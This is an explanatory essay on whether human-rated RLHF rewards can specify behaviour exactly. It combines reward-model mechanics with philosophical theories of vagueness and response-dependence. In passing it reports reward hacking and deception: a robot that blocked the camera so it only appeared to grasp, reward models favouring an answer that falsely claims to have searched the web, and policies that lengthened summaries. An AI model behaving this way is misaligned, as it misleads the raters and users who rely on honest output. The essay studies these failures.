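# Whether human-rated reward signals can specify behaviour exactly

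## How human ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare outputs, developers turn the comparisons into a numerical score, and training changes the system so that its outputs score higher. The method took its modern form in 2017, in research on video games and simulated robots, and later became a standard stage in building chatbots. Developers still use it. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a public account of how it trained and tested the model, Anthropic writes that paid workers help to improve its models through "preference selection". The *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the kinds of text in its training corpus.

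A score made in this way can specify behaviour exactly only if it rests on something that settles, for every possible output, whether that output is desired. Two requests to a chatbot show why one might doubt that it does. If a user types "multiply 17 by 24", 408 is right and every other number is wrong. If a user pastes in a long document and types "write a concise summary of this report", many different summaries would do, many would not, and some would be borderline cases, to which "concise" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Lambert draws much the same contrast in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, between two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish and the question of who is president of the United States. Readers can easily say which poem they like better, but it is much less clear what would make one of them wrong.

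### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. This procedure is the same whatever the source of the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's work, set out the usual vocabulary. The system is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response. Most work on chatbots treats each prompt as a separate one-step problem, so the aim becomes a high average reward over prompts and the policy's responses to them.

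In a game, the reward comes with the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives winning and losing as the natural case, and adds engineering problems where designers can build a reward from measurable quantities such as energy use or collision rate. Most of what people want from a language model can't be measured this way.

The same problem had already come up in robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked how to write a reward for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A rough approximation can lead to behaviour that scores well without doing the job. They proposed having people watch and judge the behaviour instead, which works even when people can recognise the behaviour they want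 but cannot demonstrate it.

The researchers' best-known demonstration was a simulated robot doing a backflip, a task that OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) called "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The robot learned from about 900 comparisons between pairs of short video clips, which took a person less than an hour to make. The OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, combining backward rotation with height and a few other terms. It produced a backflip too, though in their opinion a much less elegant one. This is one anecdote, and its measure of success is itself a human judgment, but it makes a good case that people can convey a goal they would struggle to write down. It leaves open whether that goal had an exact boundary, since the raters only had to choose which of two clips was closer to a backflip, not decide what counts as one.

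### From verdicts to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a task similar to the "concise summary" request. The team, at OpenAI, trained language models in three stages to summarise Reddit posts.

Raters are people who score or compare outputs to produce training data. For each post, the team drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the poster's own summary, and asked a rater to pick the better of two. The team released a dataset of 64,832 of these verdicts. Asking for comparisons instead of scores is a practical choice, because Christiano and colleagues found that people gave comparisons more easily in some domains and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

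Next, the developers fit a reward model to the verdicts. This is a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. In practice it is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that produces a score. What ties the scores to the verdicts is a formula, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, gives in this form:

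P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A and B are two outputs for the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for them. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. P is the predicted probability that a rater who sees the pair will choose A. If the scores are equal, the exponent is 0 and P is one half. If A is ahead by 1 point, P is about 0.73; by 2 points, 0.88; by 3 points, 0.95. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero at the average score of the posters' own summaries. The formula goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the difference in points.

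Fitting means searching for scores that make the recorded verdicts probable. For each verdict, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the reward model scores summary A 2 points above summary B and the rater chose A, the penalty is about 0.13. If the rater chose B, it is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. Training on tens of thousands of pairs yields a function that can score summaries no rater has seen.

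In the 2017 version, raters could also answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the "cannot compare" answers, so whatever made those pairs hard to compare had no effect on the reward. They also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, however far apart the clips are, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95 per cent. They describe this as an allowance for error. Neither method distinguishes a rater who made a mistake from one who faced a pair with no right answer.

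The last stage trains the policy. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards higher scores. Training also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, partly because the reward model has only seen a certain range of outputs and its scores mean less outside that range. Some newer methods, as Liu and colleagues explain, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, but still rely on the same formula. The formula makes r a predictor of choices, and using r as the quantity to maximise is a convention. The Anthropic paper says there is "no good reason" for it beyond earlier practice, and suggests that a heavier penalty for bad outputs might work better.

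The procedure worked well as measured by raters' preferences. Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate posters. But the policies had also learned to write longer summaries, and length differences explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at the largest size. Stiennon and colleagues remark that judging quality involves "an arbitrary decision" about how to trade length against coverage, but someone who asks for a concise summary is mostly asking for a particular trade-off between the two.

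Scoring an answer to 17 × 24 doesn't require raters, because a checker, a program that decides whether an output passes, can compare the answer with 408. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checker replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Scoring summaries still mostly requires raters, or reward models built from their verdicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with verifiable rewards, advises developers to make a task verifiable if they can, but acknowledges that this is mostly not possible for open-ended helpfulness.

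### Three questions in one

Whether a human-rated reward can specify behaviour exactly may depend on whether the question is about the standard, the verdicts or the system's eventual behaviour.

The standard is what determines whether an output counts as desired. It is exact if every possible output either definitely meets it or definitely fails it. The standard for answering 17 × 24 is exact, but the standard for a concise summary looks inexact because some summaries seem to be borderline cases.

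Raters' verdicts may also fail to match the standard they are meant to apply. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with unlimited time. Critical errors are hardly borderline cases, so a sharper definition of a good summary would not have helped those evaluators much.

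Even if raters judged every output perfectly, the resulting reward might not determine exactly what the system does. Training raises the score that the reward model predicts, and those predictions can be wrong on outputs unlike the ones raters saw. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other pretends to have done the search and gives a fluent account with subtle inaccuracies. The reward models strongly preferred the second, although the test's designers had marked it as worse. People wrote both answers by hand, so the example shows a possible failure but is little evidence of how common it is.

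Casper and colleagues similarly divide the problems of RLHF into those of human feedback, the reward model and the policy. Their formal account assumes that a person's desires fit some reward function, and it models feedback as the person's response to an example plus random noise. A reward function gives every output a number, so on this assumption the person's desires always either favour one of two summaries or rank them equally, and the only open issue is how well the feedback reveals this. They acknowledge that the framework departs from reality in several ways. The simplification is common, but it assumes away much of the question of whether the person's standard covers every summary. If the standard doesn't cover a particular summary, a rating of that summary can be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

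### Exact, accurate, agreed, checkable

When the question is 17 × 24, the standard is exact, an attentive rater's verdicts are accurate, raters agree with one another, and a program can check the answer. These are four different properties, but they are easy to confuse because they occur together here.

Stiennon and colleagues set out to produce summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". The length limit is an exact standard, because any summary either has fewer than 48 tokens or does not, but the standard for how good a summary is is not guaranteed to be exact.

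Accuracy is how closely verdicts match the standard they are meant to apply. A tired rater who accepts 398 as the product of 17 and 24 has given an inaccurate verdict on an exact standard. Writers on the subject often describe every shortfall as inaccuracy. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which AI graders score answers against rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria. It describes human and AI graders as imperfect approximations to an unattainable "oracle" that returns the true verdict on every pair of response and criterion. This description is right for the criterion "the answer is 408", except that the oracle is easy to attain there. For "the summary is concise", it assumes that a true verdict exists in every case and that the only difficulty is finding it, and that assumption needs an argument.

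Agreement between raters measures whether their verdicts match, not whether they are correct. OpenAI reported that a robot in its 2017 experiments, meant to learn to grasp objects, instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Raters watching from that angle could have agreed unanimously and all been wrong. Imperfect agreement does not by itself show what went wrong, either. In the Reddit study, raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Either carelessness or a standard that leaves many pairs undecided could produce figures like these.

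A task is checkable if a program can score its outputs. Some tasks have an exact standard but are still not checkable. For example, every computer program either eventually stops or runs forever, but Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no checker can correctly determine which for every program.

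## Exact and inexact concepts

The doubt about whether every summary is either concise or not is an instance of an old problem in philosophy. Stephan Körner set out a clear version of it in *Conceptual Thinking* (1955). In his account, the rules for a concept require people to apply it to some objects and not to others. Many concepts also have neutral candidates, objects to which people may apply the concept or not without breaking any rule. Körner called concepts with neutral candidates inexact and those without them exact.

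Shepherdson's memoir of a Bristol colleague, *Stephan Körner* (2002), gives "table" as a typical inexact concept. People learn it from examples of tables and non-tables, but however many examples a teacher gives, some objects, such as a small stool, remain unclear. The concept "even integer", by contrast, has no unclear cases. Körner's *The Philosophy of Mathematics* (1960) makes the general point that mathematical concepts are exact, while the characteristics people perceive in things can have borderline cases.

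"Prime number" is an exact concept. A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide evenly. The number 408 is not prime, because it equals 17 × 24, and being next to 409, which is prime, does not change that. The definition also applies to numbers too large for anyone to have tested. "Concise" is inexact. For a report of 10,000 words, a 100-word summary that covers the main points is concise, and a 5,000-word summary is not. But someone can understand the word and still hesitate over a 400-word summary, or call it concise one day and not the next.

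Körner concluded that a logic with only "true" and "false" does not fit inexact concepts, and added a third value, "neutral". An "or" statement is true if one of its parts is true, and an "and" statement is false if one of its parts is false. Any other compound statement is true or false only if settling its neutral parts could not change that value. If a 400-word summary is a neutral candidate for "concise", then "it is concise or under 500 words" is true, while "it is concise and under 500 words" is neutral.

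The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* argues that speakers are not free to decide neutral cases, using a comparison with spelling. A writer who prefers "judgment" loses no confidence on learning that "judgement" is also correct. But someone who has called a ferry seaworthy and then learns that it is a borderline case should withdraw the claim, which would be unnecessary if "seaworthy" were just one of two permitted descriptions. If this is right, people should suspend judgement about borderline cases. On Körner's view, a rater who has to choose anyway is exercising a freedom, but on the encyclopedia's view the rater is asserting more than the evidence supports.

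### What vagueness is not

Most philosophers now use "vagueness" for what Körner called inexactness. In everyday speech, "vague" also covers several other things, some of which are compatible with an exact standard.

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. "Child" can mean someone's offspring, of any age, or a person who has not grown up. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but the second meaning still has borderline cases. Similarly, a user who pastes in two documents and asks for a concise summary of "this report" can say which document they meant, but they can't remove the unclear cases of "concise" in the same way. They could announce that "concise" will mean "under 500 words", but that gives the word a new definition.

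"Prime number" is an exact concept even though it covers infinitely many numbers. If someone asks for a prime between 400 and 410, then 401 and 409 are both right and every other answer is wrong. Similarly, a report can have many good summaries even if the standard for summaries is exact. The standard would be inexact only if some summaries neither clearly met it nor clearly failed it.

Categories can also overlap. *Explaining vague language* (2024) criticises the economist Barton Lipman's definition of vagueness as a speaker's random choice between words for the same situation. Someone might call a square a rectangle on some occasions and a rhombus on others, but a square is clearly both. Variation in what people call something is therefore weak evidence of vagueness unless we know that the descriptions are incompatible.

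Some concepts involve several criteria at once. A good summary, for example, is accurate, complete, readable and short, and these criteria can conflict. Mellor's *Imprecision and Explanation* (1967), which builds on a distinction like Körner's, discusses the word "tributary". Where two rivers join, people usually expect the tributary to be both the shorter branch and the one that carries less water. If the shorter branch carries more water, it is a neutral candidate. Better measurements of length and flow would not help, because neither criterion ranks above the other. A fixed rule for weighing criteria removes this problem. An examination in which the essay counts for 60 per cent and the oral for 40 gives every candidate a definite total, however many skills it tests. Nobody has agreed on such a rule for "good summary", as Stiennon and colleagues found when they had to trade length against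 coverage.

Mellor also separates inexactness from imprecision. The size of Cambridge differs somewhat depending on whether it is measured by the number of commuters, the number of households or the reach of the telephone exchanges. Mellor therefore treats the city's size as an interval that includes all the figures, for example from 92,000 to 94,800. The concept is then imprecise but exact, since "the size is in this interval" is either true or false. This only works for quantities with a unit. If people could only say that one material is harder than another, and not by how much, they could not give an interval. Mellor thinks that calling something "half a tributary" doesn't help either. By this test "good summary" remains inexact, because people can often rank summaries but share no unit of goodness.

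### Adding one word at a time

A concept can be vague even if it depends on only one quantity. The standard demonstration is the sorites, or paradox of the heap, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived around 400 BCE. For "concise", with a report of 10,000 words, it goes like this:

1. A summary of 100 words is concise.
2. If a summary of n words is concise, it is still concise after someone adds one harmless word.
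3. Therefore a summary of 5,000 words is concise.

The first premise is plainly true. The second is hard to deny, since nobody can point to a single word whose addition makes a concise summary long-winded. But applying the second premise 4,900 times leads to the conclusion, which is plainly false. Nobody would accept the same argument about primes, because 409 is prime and 410 is not.

The obvious response is to reject premise 2. The logician George Boolos pointed out that there is a direct case against premises like it. Premise 2 implies that if a 100-word summary is concise, a 5,000-word one is too. But in ordinary logic, if premise 2 is false, then for some number n, a summary of n words is concise and one of n + 1 words is not. That is as hard to believe as the conclusion.

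Epistemicists hold that there is a longest concise summary, say one of 437 words, and that nobody can know which length it is. The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains this ignorance with a margin for error. Suppose the line falls at 437 words. Someone who judges a 437-word summary to be concise is right, but would have judged a 438-word summary the same way and been wrong. They are right only by luck, so they don't know that the summary is concise. People can therefore know that a summary is concise only if it is some distance from the line.

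The strongest objection is that nothing seems able to put the line at 437 words instead of 438. Nobody chose it, and people's use of "concise" looks far too loose to fix it. Williamson replies that the line depends on many speakers' usage in a way too complicated to trace, much as long-range weather depends on tiny disturbances. That explains why nobody could find the line, but known physical laws connect disturbances to storms, and no one has stated a law connecting usage to a word count. Williamson also suggests that a statement is false by default if nothing makes it true. This requires a sharp boundary between the lengths at which something makes "concise" true and the lengths at which nothing does, so the original difficulty returns.

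Supervaluationists also reject premise 2, but they do not believe in a hidden line. Fine's version of their theory, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. The way people use "concise" leaves its meaning incomplete, and there are many acceptable ways to complete it. Each of these, called a precisification, draws a sharp line through the borderline cases and leaves the clear cases alone. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

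Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for "concise" run from 300 to 600 words. A 250-word summary is concise on all 301 precisifications, so it is concise. A 400-word summary is concise on the 201 that set the cut-off at 400 or more but not on the other 100, so "it is concise" is neither true nor false. "It is concise or it is not" is true, because it holds on every precisification. "If the 400-word summary is concise, it would still be concise with one harmless word removed" is true for the same reason. Both statements are neutral in Körner's three-valued logic, where the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts, not on the connection between them. This is an advantage for supervaluationism, since people who are unsure whether the 400-word summary or the shortened one is concise are still sure that if the first is, so is the second.

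Supervaluationism has a drawback when applied to the sorites. Every precisification has a cut-off somewhere, so premise 2 is false on all of them and therefore false. "Some length is the longest concise length" is then true, because it is true on every precisification, yet no particular length can truly be called the longest concise length. When critics press the point, supervaluationists explain that they do not mean there is really a threshold. The critics reply that supervaluationists are then no longer using "there is" and "true" in the usual way. Michael Tye makes the related complaint that an ambiguous sentence that would be true on each of its readings is not true until someone chooses a reading, and the same may apply to an incomplete sentence.

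According to the other main theory, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. "It is concise" might have degree 1 for summaries of up to 300 words and then fall evenly to 0 at 600, so that a summary of 450 words would be concise to degree 0.5. Under a rule introduced by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, if q is less true than p, "if p then q" falls short of 1 by the difference. Each added word between 300 and 600 lowers the degree by 1/300, so each instance of premise 2 in that range is about 0.997 true. The premise is appealing because it is nearly true, but over 300 steps the small losses reduce the degree from 1 to 0.

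Some objections concern compound statements. If "it is concise" is half true of a 450-word summary, so is "it is concise and it is not concise", which looks like a contradiction. This may be less damaging than it looks, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people were as ready to say "both" as "neither" about borderline cases. The more serious objection is that the theory needs many sharp lines, one where the degree first drops below 1 and others between every two neighbouring degrees. Defenders answer that a polygon with enough sides is a good model of a circle. That is fair for a model, but someone still has to choose the numbers. Shepherdson doubts there is a principled way to do so, and thinks the best method for most concepts would be a vote. The degree to which a small stool is a table would then be the share of some group that agrees it is one,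 which depends on who is in the group. Körner preferred to stay with three values.

Contextualists think that what "concise" covers shifts slightly as people judge one case after another, so no neighbouring pair ever seems to fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Diana Raffman, who holds a version of this view, predicted that people who move along a series from blue to green and then turn back would call some items green that they had called blue on the way out. She and two psychologists confirmed this in an experiment. Verdicts on borderline items therefore depend partly on what a person has just judged, whether or not contextualism is right about the paradox. Jason Stanley objects that a speaker can keep the meaning fixed by using "concise" only once, as in "if this summary is concise then that one is too, and if that one is then the next one is too", and the argument seems just as strong.

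### Missing information and incomplete questions

The theories disagree about whether "is a 400-word summary concise?" has an answer. The distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases helps clarify this disagreement. In a relative borderline case, the question has an answer, but a particular method of inquiry can't reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of murder cases in which detectives could not tell which of two identical twins was guilty. Some of these cases became solvable when detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. In an absolute borderline case, no possible inquiry would settle the matter, because the question itself is incomplete. For example, if someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, everyone can know exactly what happened and still be unable to say whether the man was decapitated.

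A rater judging a summary can be unsure because they lack information or because the concept they are applying is inexact. A rater who has read a summary but not the report can't tell whether it leaves out the main finding, and reading the report will often settle this. Rereading the report, counting the words or asking more English speakers will not settle whether a 400-word summary is concise. The two kinds of uncertainty can feel much the same to the rater.

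A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though most people would assume that there is no answer to where it begins. The philosopher Israel Scheffler thought that such mistakes were a reason never to declare a question unanswerable on grounds of meaning. That is probably too strong, since no one has suggested what discovery could settle the case of the two-headed man, but the mistakes are a reason to look hard for missing information first. Unanswerable questions can also be exact. Fine mentions a statement about twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) that may be undecidable but is neither vague nor ambiguous. The question of whether a computer program ever stops is similar.

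Epistemicists think that every borderline case is like this. If they are right, "concise" sets an exact standard that nobody can fully know, and every 400-word summary definitely either meets or fails it. Anyone who calls the standard inexact is therefore assuming that epistemicism is false. Most philosophers do assume this, and they have a good reason, though not a proof, because it is hard to say what would fix a hidden line.

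### Borderline cases of borderline cases

Körner's scheme sorts summaries into concise, not concise and neutral, which replaces one boundary with two. If the neutral cases begin at 301 words, a single word can move a summary from concise to neutral, which is no more plausible than a single word moving it from concise to not concise. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, because the concept of a borderline case has borderline cases of its own.

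The same difficulty affects the other theories. A supervaluationist has to say which cut-offs are acceptable, and "from 300 to 600" was an arbitrary choice. In a theory of degrees, some summary has to be the last one that is concise to degree 1. Epistemicists are better placed, because they already accept one hidden line and can add more.

Crispin Wright considers higher-order vagueness an illusion, and Raffman notes that people do not talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of the concept reply that people rarely repeat "million" either, although "a million million" makes sense. Their better argument is that "borderline" is itself open to a sorites argument, as in the case of the 301st word.

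*Concepts Without Boundaries* (Sainsbury, 1990) concludes that having borderline cases is not enough to make a concept vague. Sainsbury invents the word "child*", which applies to anyone whose heart has beaten fewer than a million times, does not apply to anyone whose heart has beaten more than 1,000,050 times, and is borderline for everyone in between. The word has borderline cases by definition, but it is as sharp as "prime number" because both cutoffs are exact. By contrast, the "cannot compare" answer in the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues has no exact cutoff, since for some pairs it will be unclear whether a rater is undecided enough to choose it.

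Fine later took a more radical position, arguing in work from 2020 that no case is borderline in itself, only relative to a range of cases. Someone judging whether summaries are concise, as their length increases one word at a time from 100 words to 5,000, must suspend judgement somewhere, but there is no particular length at which they must do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the bubble in a spirit level, which has to be somewhere but can move. Fine's view suits "concise" better than "decapitate" or "tributary", where a single odd case is puzzling on its own.

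### Cases that nobody foresaw

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had worked closely with Ludwig Wittgenstein, argued in 1945 that most concepts that apply to the world would be incomplete even if speakers could classify every case they could meet today. He called this open texture. One of his examples was gold. Chemists have precise tests for gold that normally leave no doubt. But if a substance passed all the tests and also gave off a new kind of radiation, the existing definition would not settle whether to call it gold. Chemists could add tests for that case, but another unforeseen case could still arise.

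Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. He thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness, but no list of rules could anticipate everything. Fine allows for the same idea by distinguishing predicates that have borderline cases from those that merely could have them. "Prime number" has no open texture, because its definition applies to all whole numbers and no unexpected new ones will appear. "Concise summary" does have open texture, since someone could write a 60-word summary in abbreviations that only its reader understands, or a summary in the form of a table whose rows expand when clicked. Whether these are concise depends on what one counts, which nobody had a reason to decide until recently.

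Concepts are likely to be unclear in unfamiliar cases, because people leave criteria undeveloped where they see no need for a decision. Training can lead to such cases by moving a policy's outputs away from the ones that raters originally saw. A standard that was clear for every summary in the training data may be unclear for a new sort of summary.

### Classifying without boundaries

An inexact standard can still be a good one. In §88 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein considers the instruction "stand roughly here" and asks whether it might not work perfectly. Someone could make it more exact by drawing a chalk line around the spot, and more exact still by using the line's edge, since the line has a width. But by then the extra exactness has no function. Wittgenstein thought that people use "inexact" as a reproach for something that achieves its goal less well than something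 more exact would. There is no single ideal of exactness, because the exactness needed depends on the goal.

"Write a concise summary of this report" usually works as well as a request with an exact word limit. A colleague will produce something of suitable length if they understand what the summary is for, and a limit of 300 words might make the result worse if the report needed 320. A standard can therefore be useful to people who share a purpose without being exact.

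Sainsbury blames the puzzle of how a word can sort things without dividing them on a picture in which concepts are pigeon-holes and classifying means assigning each thing to a set. An object either definitely belongs to a set or definitely does not, so if some objects are neither definitely red nor definitely not red, there is no set of red things. By the same argument, there is no set of concise summaries. Adding a third set for the unclear cases leads back to "child*", and Sainsbury says of adding more divisions that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A theory of degrees does not solve the problem either, because it assigns each object an exact number.

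Sainsbury's alternative starts from the colour spectrum, which has "bands, but no bounds". Red, orange and yellow are clearly distinct, but however closely one looks, there is no line between them. Nobody would say that the spectrum fails to classify colours. He suggests thinking of vague concepts as magnetic poles. Some objects cluster firmly around one pole, some around another, and some are pulled without joining either cluster. The spectrum is convincing evidence that people can classify without sharp boundaries, though it does not by itself identify the false step in the sorites argument.

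The image of poles also fits how people learn such words. A learner grasps "red" together with "yellow", "green" and "blue", and the only typical examples of "not red" are things of other colours. Similarly, a mountain is not a child, but only the contrast with "adult" helps people learn what "child" excludes. Which cases are clear may therefore depend on which other words are available. Sainsbury reports that people who sort items into "young" and "old" use those words differently once they can also choose "middle-aged". Raters who can only call a summary "concise" or "long-winded" might likewise move some summaries out of both groups if the form also offered "about right".

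## Whether raters report the standard or set it

A rater who can only answer "concise" or "long-winded" must choose one for a 400-word summary. There are two ways to understand the verdict. On the detecting reading, a standard for concise summaries exists independently of the rater, who reports whether the summary meets it and can be wrong. On the constituting reading, the rater's approval makes the summary count as concise, so the verdict can't be wrong.

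The two readings can agree about every verdict, so the difference between them is easy to miss. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro both accept that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these actions because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the actions are pious because the gods love them. Similarly, even if raters' verdicts matched a standard perfectly, we could still ask whether the raters detect the standard or set it. Detecting a standard doesn't make it any more exact, but if raters set it, their choices might make it exact even though the word "concise" is not.

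### The scorer and the scoring rule

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difference with a game, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). At first the players keep score themselves, applying the scoring rule as well as they can and usually agreeing. Later they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. "The score is what the scorer says it is" is now true in the sense that nobody can overturn a ruling. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. A ruling can be final and still wrong, as when a drunk cricket scorer records a run although the batsman never moved.

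Hart contrasts this with a game of "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer can't make a mistake. In cricket, a player who says "that was a run" is applying the scoring rule unofficially, but in scorer's discretion the player can only be predicting what the scorer will say.

Raters' verdicts are final during training, since developers fit the reward model to them whether or not they are right. Hart's example shows that verdicts can be final both in cricket and in scorer's discretion. Developers seem to think they are playing something like cricket. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, compared raters' verdicts with their own, which would have little point if raters could not be wrong. But the fitting procedure is the same in both games, because the reward model only learns to predict verdicts, which is all that a player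 of scorer's discretion can do.

### Which way the dependence runs

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains a test that Crispin Wright devised for telling the two readings apart. A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. Wright asks whether people's best judgments track the extension or determine it, and starts from a statement that both sides can accept:

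If conditions are good, then x is red if and only if a person judges x to be red.

Wright sets four requirements for concluding that judgments determine what is red. Anyone who understands "red" must be able to see by reflection alone that things are red exactly when people judge them red in good conditions. The description of good conditions must say more than "whatever it takes to judge correctly". It must also not assume any facts about which things are red. Finally, there must be no other explanation for why people's judgments match what is red. Pain fails this last requirement, because people may always be right about their own pains without their judgments creating the pains.

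Red passes the test because we can describe good conditions for judging colour, including a clear view, attention, normal eyesight and the light of a cloudy summer noon, without saying what colour anything is. "Pear-shaped" fails because a person has to look at an object from several sides to judge its shape, and the object must keep its shape while they do, which assumes that it has a shape before anyone has judged it. Several people could look from different sides at once, but we would still trust measurement over their judgement, and we know only from experience that careful looking and careful measuring usually agree.

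Philosophers use the term "response-dependent" for concepts that work the way Wright thinks "red" does. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) defines a response-dependent account as one that identifies an attribute with a disposition to produce certain responses in certain beings under certain conditions. The course notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) give "humorous", "fashionable" and "nauseating" as intuitive examples.

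The product of 17 and 24 and a limit of 48 tokens are like shape, because calculating or counting can show that a rater's impression is wrong. "Enjoyable to read" is more like "humorous". "Concise" seems to be in between, since anyone can count the words, but whether 400 is too many depends at least partly on readers' patience.

The philosopher Mark Johnston argues against extending response-dependence much further than "nauseating". "John believes the rose is red because it is red" is a real explanation. If "it is red" just meant "people judge it red in good conditions", we could substitute the longer phrase, and John would believe that the rose is red because people, John included, judge it red in good conditions, which explains nothing. The same happens with "the rater approved the summary because it was concise". "It made her sick because it was nauseating" was never much of an explanation,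 so the substitution loses nothing there. The argument assumes that two statements anyone can see to be equivalent are interchangeable within a causal explanation. If this plausible assumption is right, the argument counts against the constituting reading of "concise" and even more against that of "accurate".

### From definite verdicts to an exact standard

The constituting reading is still tempting, because it seems to produce an exact standard from an inexact word:

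1. Each verdict is definite, because the rater clicks either "concise" or "long-winded".
2. A summary is concise if and only if the rater clicks "concise".
3. Therefore every summary is definitely concise or definitely not.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there is a single rater. The main difficulty for epistemicists is explaining what could put a hidden line at 437 words instead of 438. The argument avoids this difficulty because the rater sets the line by clicking, so it isn't hidden.

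However, the ratings in the first premise are definite because the form requires a choice. A rater who can't decide still has to click something, and a coin toss would be just as definite. So the argument depends on the second premise, and it must be plausible that the click makes the summary concise even when the rater was close to guessing.

### A rater who cannot be wrong

If raters' verdicts set the standard, no rater can be mistaken, even one who clicks the wrong button by accident. A rater who accepts 398 as the product of 17 and 24 makes it the desired answer. The robot that put its hand between the camera and the object did what its trainers wanted, as long as it fooled the raters.

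One reply is to accept this where it does no harm. If the aim is only to produce jokes that a particular person finds funny, it is hard to see how that person's laughter could be mistaken. But few requests to a chatbot are like this. A user who types "write a concise summary of this report", for example, also wants the summary to be true to the report.

Wright's reply is better. He says that only judgments made in good conditions determine what is red, so a colour-blind person, or anyone looking in dim light, can be wrong about colour even if colour is response-dependent. Similarly, a supporter of the constituting reading can say that a summary is concise if and only if an attentive rater who has read the report would call it so. A hasty rater can then be wrong, and a slip of the mouse doesn't count. But allowing for these mistakes means giving up the first premise, because the standard now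 consists of what the rater would conclude after proper consideration rather than of recorded clicks. Such a rater may well conclude that a 400-word summary could go either way.

Raters' standards can also drift together. If chatbots accustomed everyone to long answers, raters might begin to call 900-word summaries concise. Wright and Peter Railton deal with the parallel problem for colour by tying colour to people as they actually are, so grass would still be green if everyone became colour-blind tomorrow. Simon Blackburn objects that values differ from colours. If everyone came to think it permissible to mistreat animals, that would only show that they had become worse. Developers could tie "concise" to the raters of a particular year, so that later raters could all be wrong, but the choice of year would be hard to justify except by convenience.

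### What counts as good conditions

Appealing to good conditions also brings back an inexact term. For summaries, the conditions might be that the rater has read the report, has had enough time, is attentive and knows who the summary is for. "Enough time" is open to its own sorites argument, since if 30 minutes is enough, one second less must be enough too, and so on. The appeal therefore replaces borderline summaries with borderline rating sessions, where it is unclear whether the rater had enough time.

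Developers could make the standard exact by fixing the conditions, for example by requiring raters to read for exactly 30 minutes and score at least nine out of ten on a quiz about the report. But nothing in the meaning of "concise" makes a rater who reads for 30 minutes more authoritative than one who reads for 25, so the developers would be setting the standard at least as much as the raters.

A more promising answer is that vagueness in the conditions is often harmless. If raters call a 100-word summary concise whether they have ten minutes or an hour, it doesn't matter exactly how much time is enough. The vagueness matters only when the verdict changes with the time allowed. But this is likely to happen with borderline summaries, so the answer shows that the standard is definite mainly for summaries everyone was already sure about.

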